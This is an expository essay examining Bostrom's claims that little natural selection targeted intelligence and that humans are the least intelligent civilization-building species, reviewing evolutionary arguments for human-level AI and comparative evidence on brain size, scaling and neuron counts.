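# Is human intelligence an evolutionary outlier? Bostrom's argument about selection for intelligence and what it says about machine minds

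## Bostrom's argument and the claims to be judged

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might far exceed human ability, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made two claims about how human intelligence evolved. The first, which he had already published with the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012, is that only a small part of natural selection on Earth has been selection for intelligence. The second is that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization. Both belong to a longer debate about what human evolution can show about whether engineers can build intelligent machines, what resources that would take, and how far such machines could surpass human intelligence. Much of the evidence on both claims comes from evolutionary biology.

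### Selection, fitness and intelligence

Natural selection needs three conditions, which biologists often credit to Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population differ, offspring resemble their parents in those differences, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. An organism's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave, compared with others in its population. Some birds hide seeds for the winter. If some of them remember their hiding places better than others, if chicks take after their parents in this, and if birds with better memories live through more winters, memory will improve over the generations. This is an example of selection for intelligence, in which individuals leave more offspring because they solve problems, learn or plan better.

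Brains can also change without selection for intelligence. Suppose hard winters favour larger bodies, and the genes that enlarge the body also enlarge the brain. Brains then grow even if no bird benefits from thinking better. Biologists call this direct selection on body size with a correlated response in the brain. A large brain therefore does not by itself show that there was selection for intelligence.

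*The Selfish Machine*, a discussion of natural selection and advanced AI, points out that Lewontin's criteria don't specify what causes some individuals to reproduce more than others. The criteria can be met whether a breeder decides which animals mate or a hard winter determines which survive to do so. *The Selfish Machine* treats this difference between guided and blind selection as the most important disanalogy between the evolution of organisms and that of AI systems.

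Intelligence is harder to define. Bostrom uses the word to mean a general ability that combines common sense with skill at learning, reasoning and planning across many kinds of practical and abstract problems. Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property, and others doubt that a measure that works for humans also works for crows or computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, avoids this problem by discussing specific capacities that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. He leaves open which capacities rise together, since a correlation that holds among humans may not hold elsewhere. The choice of measure affects the rest of this report because "outlier", "threshold" and "maximum" all presuppose a scale, and a species can be extreme on one scale without being extreme on others.

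### From flight to formal premises

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, put forward an early version of the evolutionary argument in May 1976, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He argued that evolution had reached intelligence more than once, which should give us great confidence that engineers could do the same "in short order". Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from the vertebrates. Birds, whose last common ancestor with humans he placed 300 million years ago, use other parts of the forebrain for tasks that mammals perform with the cortex. He reported that crows and ravens can tell that there are seven objects without counting them, while people can do this with only three or four. He compared this evidence to that of birds, bats and insects, which had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built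 an aeroplane.

Moravec also drew a lesson about computing power from flight, which is very hard until an engine has enough power for its weight, after which almost anything will fly. He estimated that the computers of 1976 fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), written within weeks, replied that even a billion times the processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence from the field's existing ideas. It added that the machines of the day might be enough if someone programmed them well. The example of animals cannot settle this dispute, because it shows that intelligence is possible but not whether machines lack computing power or the right ideas for using it.

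In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec softened the timing from "in short order" to a time span like that of other technological accomplishments. He also added the general principle that if we find that something has evolved, designing its equal cannot be impossibly difficult.

Bostrom keeps a weaker, less confident form of the principle. Engineers have matched evolution at flight, sonar and magnetic navigation, but lag far behind it at growing a body from an embryo, self-repair and immune defence. The evolution of intelligence sets, at best, an upper bound on how hard the design problem is, and that bound could lie well above anything engineers can manage. A later essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, uses the flight analogy against appeals to the brain's complexity. It describes a sceptic who expects flying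 machines to take very long to develop because evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to make birds. Such a sceptic would have been wrong about aeroplanes, but one success does not show that the reasoning always fails, as Bostrom's examples of what engineers still cannot copy suggest.

Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
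2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long.

It follows that such machines will exist before long, unless disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention intervenes. Chalmers lets "before long" mean "within centuries". Premise 2 rests on the idea that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

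An opponent could answer that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can copy, followed a history too complex to reproduce, or had enormous luck. Chalmers sharpens the dispute by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes premise 2 easier to accept, but anyone who thinks that human intelligence took an extraordinary fluke now has to reject premise 1, which Chalmers still finds plausible.

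Chalmers's conclusion extends only to human-level intelligence, so to go higher he needs a separate "extension premise", that machines more intelligent than any human will follow soon after machines as intelligent as an average one. He supports it by arguing that people will probably be able to improve whatever method first succeeds, as they improve almost every program. This argument does not cover every method. Biological reproduction, for example, already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it so that it produces geniuses. The extension premise would also fail if humans were at a limit of possible intelligence, or at a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads upward. Chalmers raises this possibility, but at that stage he says only that it has little antecedent plausibility.

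Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divided Chalmers's second premise because it covers two different routes to artificial intelligence, each of which needs its own premises. Engineers might use some method of their own, or they might repeat evolution inside a computer with genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions over many rounds.

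| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1′ | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
| 2′ | If it did, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same. |
| 3′ or 3″ | 3′: If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce human-level machine intelligence. | 3″: Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, the total optimization power of the natural selection that mattered. |
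| 4′ | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | No such step. |
| Conclusion | 5′: Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | 4″: Genetic algorithms will before long produce some of what evolution produced, human-level intelligence included. |

They define a human-level machine as one that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. They also use "non-hard" in a technical sense, to describe a world in which small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite scenario, only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life does.

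Both routes depend on premise 2′, and evolution's success on Earth supports that premise less than it seems to. Every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however rare such success is. This is an observation selection effect.

Premise 3′ has a different problem because it depends on optimism about human problem-solving. Shulman and Bostrom note that the grounds for this optimism must come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone optimistic enough does not need the argument, since good enough engineers could solve even problems that blind evolution could not. Premise 3″ depends instead on how much computing it would take to repeat evolution, so it does not initially appeal to ingenuity.

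### The small portion of selection

That calculation begins with the sentence about selection for intelligence. Much of what evolution achieved on the way to human beings is irrelevant to an engineer who wants to evolve a mind in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that "only a small portion of evolutionary optimization on Earth has been selection for intelligence." Bostrom repeated the sentence in *Superintelligence*, changing only "optimization" to "selection." It appears in chapter 2, on page 25 of the 2014 hardback, in a box titled "What would it take to recapitulate evolution?"

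The more careful claim that follows in both places is that a very small portion of all selection may have targeted the problems that engineers cannot trivially bypass. Metabolism is an example of a problem they can bypass. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that cells use to handle energy, even though the evolution of those molecules may have accounted for a large part of all the selection in Earth's history.

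So the claim lowers the estimate of how much computing is needed. An engineer who can skip the chemistry and start from nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, has far fewer trials to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom compare roughly 5×10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar cells alive today with 10<sup>19</sup> insects. The computing needed is still far beyond reach, but the claim also gives a reason to think the estimate is too high, because much of natural selection's power goes to other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems.

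Natural selection often fails to favour intelligence even where it is useful, because better brains use more energy and can delay maturity, and a short life leaves little time to benefit from learning. A search aimed at intelligence could avoid this waste. Neither text establishes how much it would save, which might be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. Bostrom concludes that, without further work, evolutionary arguments do not meaningfully constrain expectations about how hard human-level machine intelligence is to build or when it will arrive.

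The claim is plausible but imprecise, because neither text gives a number for "small portion" or proposes a way to measure it. The careful sentence also makes a different claim from the first, because a brain may depend on things that evolved for other reasons. Nerve cells, for example, rely on signalling between cells, which was improved by selection that was not for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom report a related objection in a note. Eric Baum argued in 2004 that the genome's organization already gives evolutionary search a valuable representation, so some of the work relevant to AI came before any nervous system. If Baum is right, an engineer has to redo part of that early work or find a substitute, and the task is larger than the share of selection that was for intelligence would suggest.

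Even if evolution hardly selected for intelligence, we can conclude that much higher intelligence is within easy reach only if we also assume that more selection would have kept producing gains. A trait can reach its ceiling after very little selection if gains come easily, or remain far from it after a great deal. Bostrom also describes selection for intelligence as a portion of all selection on all life, including bacteria. A tiny portion of that total could still be a large share of the selection that acted on one lineage of apes.

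### The "stupidest possible" species

The claim about where humans stand comes nineteen pages later, in a passage about genetics in the "Biological cognition" section of chapter 2 (page 44 of the hardback). Bostrom denies that we are the smartest species biology could produce. He writes that we are probably better thought of as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting ...", and that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are optimally adapted to it.

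The sentence comes from Bostrom's book, though quotation sites disagree about its source. One site lists it among quotations from the book, without a page number. Another credits it to *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session that Bostrom held on Reddit on 24 September 2014, but gives a page number, 53. That number may come from the book's 2016 paperback, where the same text falls on later pages than in the hardback.

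The words "got there first" summarize an argument about timing. Suppose that intelligence rose by small steps in the human lineage, that a technological civilization requires some minimum of it, and that a species that passes the minimum builds a civilization quickly by the standards of biological evolution. The first species to build one will then have only just passed the minimum, because evolution will have had no time to raise its intelligence further. The first and third suppositions could be false. If intelligence rose in one large jump, a species could land well above the minimum. If civilization had to wait for something else, such as a favourable climate or a long accumulation of knowledge, intelligence could have kept rising in the meantime. Bostrom does not defend either supposition in that passage.

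He does give a reason there to think that intelligence could exceed the human level. Evolution, without foresight, raised intelligence dramatically in the human lineage, even compared with the great apes, and he sees no reason to suppose that it had reached the upper limit. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* similarly argues that no natural law stipulates that humans are as intelligent as they could be. This only shifts the burden of proof, since a limit could come from something other than a law of nature, such as the energy a body can spare for its brain.

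Bostrom offers more substantial support in the pages just before the sentence, where he estimates what selection among human embryos could do. Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points, and doing so for ten generations in a row would gain less than 130. These figures assume complete knowledge of the common gene variants whose effects on intelligence add up. They come from a model, not from actual births, and a score far above anyone ever tested has no settled meaning. But the model relies on genetic variation that exists in people now, so if it is even roughly right, present humans are not at a biological maximum.

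Bostrom makes his case for machines separately, a few lines later. He says the ultimate potential of machine intelligence is vastly greater than that of organic intelligence, and he illustrates the gap by comparing transistors with nerve cells, which work on a timescale ten million times longer.

### Six claims

Readers often run these arguments together. They contain six claims, each of which could be true or false on its own evidence:

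1. Humans are an outlier: their brains, or their thinking, lie outside the range that one would predict from their relatives and from measures such as body mass.
2. Only a little of natural selection was selection for intelligence.
3. Humans stand near the lowest level of intelligence that can start a technological civilization, and not near the highest that a biological species could reach.
4. The evolution of human-level intelligence was not extremely improbable.
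5. Engineers can do better than evolution did.
6. The range of possible minds extends far above the human one.

Bostrom has long held some version of claim 1. In a short 2009 piece, also titled *Superintelligence*, he attributed human dominance to the "unique ingenuity of our brains". He is more guarded about the brain in the book. On its first page, he writes that humans think abstractly, communicate and accumulate culture far better than any other species, but he traces this to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization". One could accept that humans are an outlier in what they achieve while denying that their brains are unusual.

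The case for human-level machines does not depend on claim 1. Moravec thought that modern man was probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet, and he explained human power by culture. Clever octopuses and crows support his argument, because each independent case makes intelligence look easier to evolve. Claims 1 and 4 are in tension, because the further humans stand from all other animals, the less evidence those animals provide about how likely the final step to human intelligence was. Shulman and Bostrom partially answer this by noting that the first species to become the dominant tool-user may occupy the niche and drive out its rivals, as humans have helped to do. The absence of a second such species on Earth is therefore weak evidence that the step was hard.

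The case for human-level machines depends mostly on claims 4 and 5. If claim 4 is false, a faithful repeat of evolution might require simulating vast numbers of planets before one succeeded. Claim 2 supports claim 5, because engineers could skip the selection that wasn't for intelligence, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Engineers could also improve on evolution by leaving out mutations that always kill, whatever share of past selection was for intelligence. And even if that share was small, it might be the part that takes the most computation to reproduce.

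Participants in an online discussion of the book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), argued both sides of claim 5. One observed that a designed search can tie reproduction directly to performance on an intelligence test, which nature never does. This advantage depends on knowing what to select, and another participant asked whether anyone could write the series of tests that would lead a population toward general intelligence, given that nobody really knows which pressures did so for human ancestors.

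Claim 3 combines a statement about the minimum intelligence that civilization requires with one about how high intelligence can go, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Humans could have only just reached the minimum and still have little room above them, if the upper limit is close to it.

For the same reason, claim 1 can be true while claim 3 is false. A redwood can be much taller than every other tree in its valley and still be close to the greatest height to which a tree can lift water. The difference in height shows how unusual the redwood is, but not how much taller a tree could grow. Similarly, humans could be far more intelligent than any other ape and also be about as intelligent as a brain of living cells can become. Chalmers allowed that an opponent could propose such a limit or local maximum. Ruling it out requires evidence about what stops brains from improving,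 which a comparison between humans and chimpanzees cannot provide alone.

Claim 6 is the broadest claim and depends least on the others. If claim 3 is true, biology allows minds more intelligent than ours, though the claim doesn't settle how much more intelligent. If claim 3 is false because nerve cells are slow or use too much energy, machines made of something else might still go far beyond us. A limit on what any system could compute or learn would threaten claim 6 itself. Possible minds could also differ from ours in architecture and goals without being more intelligent. Bostrom expects most artificial intelligences to have extremely alien architectures, and perhaps extremely alien goals.

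## Testing whether the human brain is an outlier

Researchers have variously concluded that the human brain is seven times as large as expected, about three times as large, or only 10% larger. Most of the disagreement comes from choices they make before looking at the human value. To test for an outlier, they choose a measure, such as brain volume or the number of neurons, and a group of other species to compare humans with. They then fit a rule to that group, use it to predict the human value, and check whether the real value is further from the prediction than ordinary variation would explain.

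### Brain size and body size

The human brain is far from the heaviest. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel puts its weight at about 1.5 kg. Elephant brains are two to three times as heavy, and those of several whales and dolphins are four to six times as heavy. Humans don't have the heaviest brains relative to body weight either. They have the largest cerebral cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) as a share of the whole brain, but only narrowly. Estimates range from 75.5% to 84% for humans, compared with 73% for chimpanzees and 74.5% for horses.

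Raw weight is a poor guide because large animals have large brains whatever they do with them. Percentages don't solve the problem, since brains grow more slowly than bodies from one species to the next, which gives small animals an advantage. Biologists have therefore long described the relationship with a power law:

*y* = *ax*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *y* is brain mass, *x* is body mass, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researcher estimates from the data. The exponent *b* sets how fast brains grow with bodies. If *b* is 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy as another should have a brain 10<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 5.6, times as heavy. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope *b*:

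log *y* = log *a* + *b* log *x*

On such a plot, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so a brain three times the expected size is as far above the line for a mouse as for a gorilla. Theorists have argued for a slope of 0.67 if brain size scales with the body's surface area, and 0.75 if it scales with metabolic rate.

The best-known measure of distance from the line is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison made prominent in 1973. It divides an animal's brain mass by the mass the line predicts for its body size. Humans have the highest EQ of any mammal. They score between 7 and 8 relative to mammals in general and a little over 3 relative to monkeys and apes (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

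She also gives reasons to distrust EQ as a guide to ability. Capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Two brains that each exceed their expected size by half have the same EQ, but the larger one has far more extra tissue. EQ also depends on which species the researcher used to fit the line.

### Allowing for shared ancestry

Species inherit much of their anatomy from common ancestors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, but an ordinary regression treats them as if they were. If one ancient monkey species evolved a large brain for its body size and twenty descendant species kept it, the regression would count that single evolutionary change twenty times.

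Phylogenetic comparative methods correct for this by including the family tree in the calculation. In the simplest version, each trait drifts at random along the branches, which statisticians call Brownian motion. Two species that separated recently have shared most of their drift, so they should resemble each other, while species that separated long ago can differ widely. In a test for outliers, this correction keeps a cluster of close relatives from dominating the fitted line. It also gives near relatives more weight when the researcher predicts the value for one species, so a prediction for humans depends more on apes than on lemurs.

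Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, applied this method to 225 living primate species and a set of extinct hominins, the species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. They measured the volume inside the skull, which closely matches brain volume. For body mass they used females, because competition for mates can make males larger for reasons unrelated to the brain. They then removed all the hominins, including humans, and fitted the relationship between brain volume and body mass to the remaining primates. From this they predicted each hominin's brain volume, given its body mass and its place in the evolutionary tree. Each prediction was a distribution of plausible values, and they counted a species as an outlier if its real value fell outside the central 95%.

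The average predicted brain volume for a primate with a human's body mass was 438 mL. The observed human volume was 1,478 mL, which is 238% larger and 7.63 standard deviations above the mean of the predictions. With a second version of the hominin family tree, the excess was 243%.

The size of the excess depends somewhat on which specimens are used. The figure of 1,478 mL is an average for 66 fossil *Homo sapiens*, but the modern human brains that Miller and colleagues used elsewhere in their paper measured only about 1,250 to 1,270 mL. That is about 2.9 times the same predicted size, which would still put humans far outside the primate range.

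The extinct hominins were outliers too, and their excess was larger in the later species:

| Species | Female body mass | Predicted volume | Observed volume | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 30 kg | 289 mL | 458 mL | 59% |
| *Homo habilis* | 32 kg | 307 mL | 609 mL | 98% |
| *Homo erectus* | 57 kg | 438 mL | 969 mL | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 65 kg | 474 mL | 1,426 mL | 201% |
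| *Homo sapiens* | 57 kg | 438 mL | 1,478 mL | 238% |

Miller and colleagues then compared models of how this excess grew after the human and chimpanzee lines split, which their tree places 7.43 million years ago. A model with a steady direction and an increasing pace fitted best, scoring −23.38 on a scale where lower is better, against −14.58 for random drift. A model with an increasing pace but no set direction came close, at −21.93, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a separate upward trend. Neither result can be very precise, because the analysis included only nine hominin species.

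The result is different for absolute brain size. When Miller and colleagues predicted brain volume from the family tree alone, without body mass, neither humans nor Neanderthals were outliers. Humans have the largest brains of any living primate, but primate brain volumes vary almost a thousandfold, starting from 1.63 mL in mouse lemurs. In a group that varies this much, the human volume of 1,478 mL is not surprising for one species. Among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than relative size, the measure on which humans are an extreme outlier.

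Other primates are also outliers in this statistical sense. Miller and colleagues found unusually large brains for body size in the bald uakari, a South American monkey, and unusually small ones in eastern gorillas. Two subspecies of chimpanzee were outliers in opposite directions, probably because the prediction for each relied so heavily on the other. Humans stand out because they depart further from the prediction, and in more parts of the brain.

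### Why an earlier comparison found only 10%

Herculano-Houzel's laboratory had earlier found that the human brain exceeds its expected mass by only 10%. The laboratory based the expected mass on a sample of monkeys and prosimians (lemurs, bushbabies and their relatives) in which brain mass rises almost in proportion to body mass. The brain makes up about 2% of body mass in humans and in many prosimians. At 2%, a 70 kg primate would have a 1.4 kg brain, so a human brain of 1.5 kg looks ordinary. Miller and colleagues predicted 438 mL, which corresponds to less than 1% of body mass.

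Miller and colleagues object that the earlier analysis ignored ancestry. Its sample included no great apes, so it predicted human brain size from small primates that are only distantly related to humans. Great apes have smaller brains than the trend in those primates predicts for their body size. A method that gives weight to humans' closest relatives therefore predicts a smaller human brain, and the actual human brain exceeds that prediction by more.

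They also object to including the species under test when fitting the line. A regression minimizes squared distances, so a point that lies far from the others pulls the line towards itself. In ordinary regression the effect has an exact size:

distance from the line with humans included = (1 − *h*) × distance with humans left out

The quantity *h*, called leverage, lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the sample is small and when the species is at one end of the range of body mass. Because the distances are logarithms, a leverage of 0.5 would make a brain 3.4 times as large as expected seem only 1.8 times as large.

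Neanderthals are a real example of this. Miller and colleagues found them to be strong outliers when humans were left out of the comparison species, but not when humans were included.

This second objection applies less clearly to the figure of 10%. Miller and colleagues cite that figure as an example of the error, but Herculano-Houzel says the line comes from her earlier sample of simians and prosimians. If that sample did not include humans, the choice of species and the neglect of ancestry must explain the whole difference.

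Herculano-Houzel has a different explanation for the gap between humans and apes. Humans may have the brain one would expect, while the great apes, especially gorillas, evolved bodies too large for their brains. A gorilla's brain is about a third the size of a human's. If it made up 2% of body mass, the animal would weigh roughly 25 kg.

She is probably right about gorillas, and Miller and colleagues also suspect that their relative brain size is low because their bodies grew. But fossils show that the human line also gained much more brain than its growth in body size explains. Between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo sapiens*, female body mass rose from 30 to 57 kg and brain volume from 458 to 1,478 mL. Even if brains grew in strict proportion to bodies, which is the most generous assumption for her view, the larger body would account for a brain of only about 870 mL, leaving about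 600 mL unexplained.

### The parts of the brain

Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex, is not exceptionally large given the size of the rest of the brain. People often explain human ability by the size of the neocortex, which is very large relative to body mass, but so is nearly every other part of the human brain. The researchers therefore also predicted its volume from the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back that helps control movement and contributes to thinking. They found only one upward shift in the relative size of the neocortex during primate evolution, in the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and tarsiers, tens of millions of years before humans existed.

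The cerebellum grew relative to the rest of the brain at a different point, on the branch leading to the apes. The medulla, which controls functions such as breathing, was the only part whose size relative to the rest of the brain set humans apart from other primates. The human medulla is large for the size of the body but unusually small for the size of the brain, because it expanded less than the other parts.

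The cortex fills about four-fifths of the human brain, but that share is ordinary for a mammal with a brain as large as ours. Charvet and Finlay (2018), in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, explain that the cortex scales with an exponent greater than one. If its mass grew as the 1.2 power of the mass of the other parts, for example, every tenfold increase in those parts would bring a sixteenfold increase in cortex. Large brains therefore consist mostly of cortex in any species. Cortex makes up only about 20% of the brain in shrews and rodents, but when researchers plot it against whole-brain size on logarithmic scales, humans fall on the same line as other mammals. Whales with larger brains than ours have proportionately even more cortex. Evolution could therefore have produced the large human cortex by enlarging the whole brain, without any selection on the cortex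 in particular.

A similar dispute continues over the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use for planning and self-control. Larger brains devote a larger share of their cortex to this region, so it should be large in humans, but researchers disagree about whether it is even larger than expected. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, Mariana Gabi and Herculano-Houzel found that humans and seven other primate species all have about 8% of their cortical neurons there. Charvet and Finlay take no side, but they note that any human excess is so small that differences in research groups' methods could create or remove it.

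These results are evidence against the idea that humans have one oversized region that other primates lack. They don't exclude differences within regions, because Miller and colleagues compared only large divisions of the brain. Two brains with equal volumes of cortex could be wired quite differently.

### Counting neurons

Brain volume is only a proxy for what a brain contains. Until 2005, researchers estimated the number of cells in a whole brain by counting them in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up, which is unreliable when cell density varies across the brain. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator. The researcher grinds a piece of brain in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and stirs the result into an even suspension. The researcher then dyes the nuclei to make them visible and counts them in a few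 small samples to calculate the total. An antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons shows what fraction of the total came from neurons.

With this method, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the relation between brain mass and number of neurons differs among groups of mammals. In rodents, brain mass grows as the 1.55 power of the number of neurons, because the neurons also become larger. In primates the exponent is 1.056. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain 35 times as heavy, but a primate's only 11 times. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75 g brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52 g brain.

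These rules make it possible to ask what a brain of human size should contain:

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |
| Other cells | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |

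The human brain has within 8% of the number of neurons predicted for a primate brain of its size, and seven times the number predicted for a rodent brain of that size. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that humans owe their abilities to having a very large number of neurons arranged in an ordinary way. The primate prediction fits the parts of the brain less well than the total. She describes the cortex as slightly below expectation, but its 16 billion neurons are 36% fewer than the predicted 25 billion.

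*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) extended the comparison to 41 species in six groups of mammals. All the groups except primates shared one scaling rule for the cortex, with an exponent of about 1.69, while the exponent for primates was about 1.09. On this evidence, the important change in how mammals pack neurons into the cortex occurred in the ancestors of all primates, and humans inherited it.

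The human figures come from very few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the average of 86 billion neurons comes from four men, whose totals ran from about 79 to 95 billion. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. When Lent's group later used the same technique on five elderly women, they found an average of 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion, so the two intervals barely touch. Goriely finds that none of the differences in sex, age, brain weight or laboratory procedure clearly explains the discrepancy. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure and stressed how hard it is to obtain human brains for such work, though he too advised caution in using the figure.

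Despite this uncertainty, the human neuron count fits the primate rule much better than the rodent rule. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 g, and the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons for a brain of that weight. The count of 67 billion is 17% lower than this but still six times what the rodent rule predicts. However, the primate rule fails among individual people. In Goriely's reanalysis, the lightest of the five women's brains, at 1,014 g, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 g, had 63 billion. The rule describes differences between species, so it can't be used to infer that people with larger heads have more neurons.

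Whether humans have the most neurons of any animal depends on which part of the brain is counted. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

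The two counting methods give conflicting answers for whales. Earlier counts from microscope slices put 12.8 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex and more than 37 billion in a pilot whale's, over twice the human number. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) divided half of a minke whale's cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each with the fractionator, and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion neurons, about what one would expect in a relative of cows with a cortex that size. They suspect that the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. The two methods have usually agreed in other species, so a fourfold disagreement is hard to dismiss as normal error. The new count comes from a single animal and doesn't directly test the figure for pilot whales. If it is typical, humans probably have more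 cortical neurons than any other animal, with about twice as many as gorillas and orangutans.

The neuron counts don't contradict the result of Miller and colleagues, because they concern a different prediction. Herculano-Houzel predicts what a 1.5 kg brain contains, while Miller and colleagues predict how large a brain a 57 kg body will have. A brain can be far larger than expected for its body and still have the ordinary composition of a large primate brain. Herculano-Houzel states that her scaling rules leave out both body size and ancestry, so they cannot show that a primate of human body mass should have a brain as large as ours. She also argues that it makes little sense, in light of evolution, to treat humans as an exception to rules that hold for other primates. But an outlier doesn't have to break any law of evolution, since one lineage may have changed much faster than its relatives.

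### Humans among other mammals

To see how unusual such fast change is, one has to look beyond primates. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, assembled brain and body masses for 1,504 mammal species and found that the relationship is not a straight line even on logarithmic scales. It bends, so they added a squared term:

log *y* = log *a* + *b* log *x* + *c* (log *x*)<sup>2</sup>

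Their estimate of *c* is −0.019, which is negative, so the curve flattens as bodies get larger. Among the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44% less per unit of body mass than among the smallest. Earlier researchers fitted a separate straight line to each order of mammals and proposed different biological rules for each. A single curve fits better than all those lines together, and birds show a similar bend.

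This affects every EQ calculated from a straight line. When the true relationship bends downward, a straight line predicts brains that are too large for the heaviest animals, so their EQs come out too low. The correction probably doesn't weaken the human result, because humans are near the heavy end of the primate range and a curve would tend to lower their expected brain size, which would raise their EQ.

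Venditti and colleagues then used the curve to estimate how fast relative brain size evolved on each branch of the mammal tree. The highest rate they give is for the branch leading to humans, at 23 times the background rate for mammals. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, comes close at about 21 times. The rate was 16 times the background on the branch leading to elephants and 9 times on that of the bowhead whale.

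In these models, a rate of 23 means that the variance of change is 23 times the background level. The typical size of a change rises with the square root of the variance, so a branch with this rate would typically show changes about 4.8 times as large, on the logarithmic scale, as an ordinary branch of the same duration, not 23 times as large. The rate also has no direction: a lineage whose relative brain size shrank quickly would have as high a rate as one whose brain grew, so the mouse's rate doesn't imply that it became more intelligent.

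The total amount of change also depends on how long the fast evolution lasted. The elephants' branch lasted about 40 million years at 16 times the background rate, equivalent to some 660 million years of ordinary mammalian change. If the human branch began 7.43 million years ago, as in the tree that Miller and colleagues used, the same calculation gives about 170 million years. So human brains evolved extremely fast for a short time, while elephant brains evolved faster than the background rate for much longer.

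Venditti and colleagues found a long-term trend towards larger brains relative to body size in only three orders of mammals: primates, carnivores and rodents. The trend was strongest in primates, whose brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of their evolutionary tree, while their bodies grew on fewer than 65%. It had been under way for over 55 million years, so the human lineage sped up a trend that already existed among primates.

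The bend in the curve may come from ordinary variation within species. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found nearly the same curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg; the real one weighs 7.8 kg. They then compared individuals within each of 376 vertebrate species that had at least ten measured animals. Larger individuals tend to have larger brains, but brain size rises less steeply with body size in large species than in small ones, so joining the slopes of many species produces a curve. When Baker and colleagues allowed each species its own slope, the bend across species disappeared.

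Among the species with positive slopes, body mass accounted for only about 4% of the variation in slope, and it is still unknown why slopes are shallower in large species. The finding makes the baseline for humans more credible, because the expected brain size no longer depends on a special rule for each group, but it does not explain why the human brain lies so far above that baseline.

### What each measure supports

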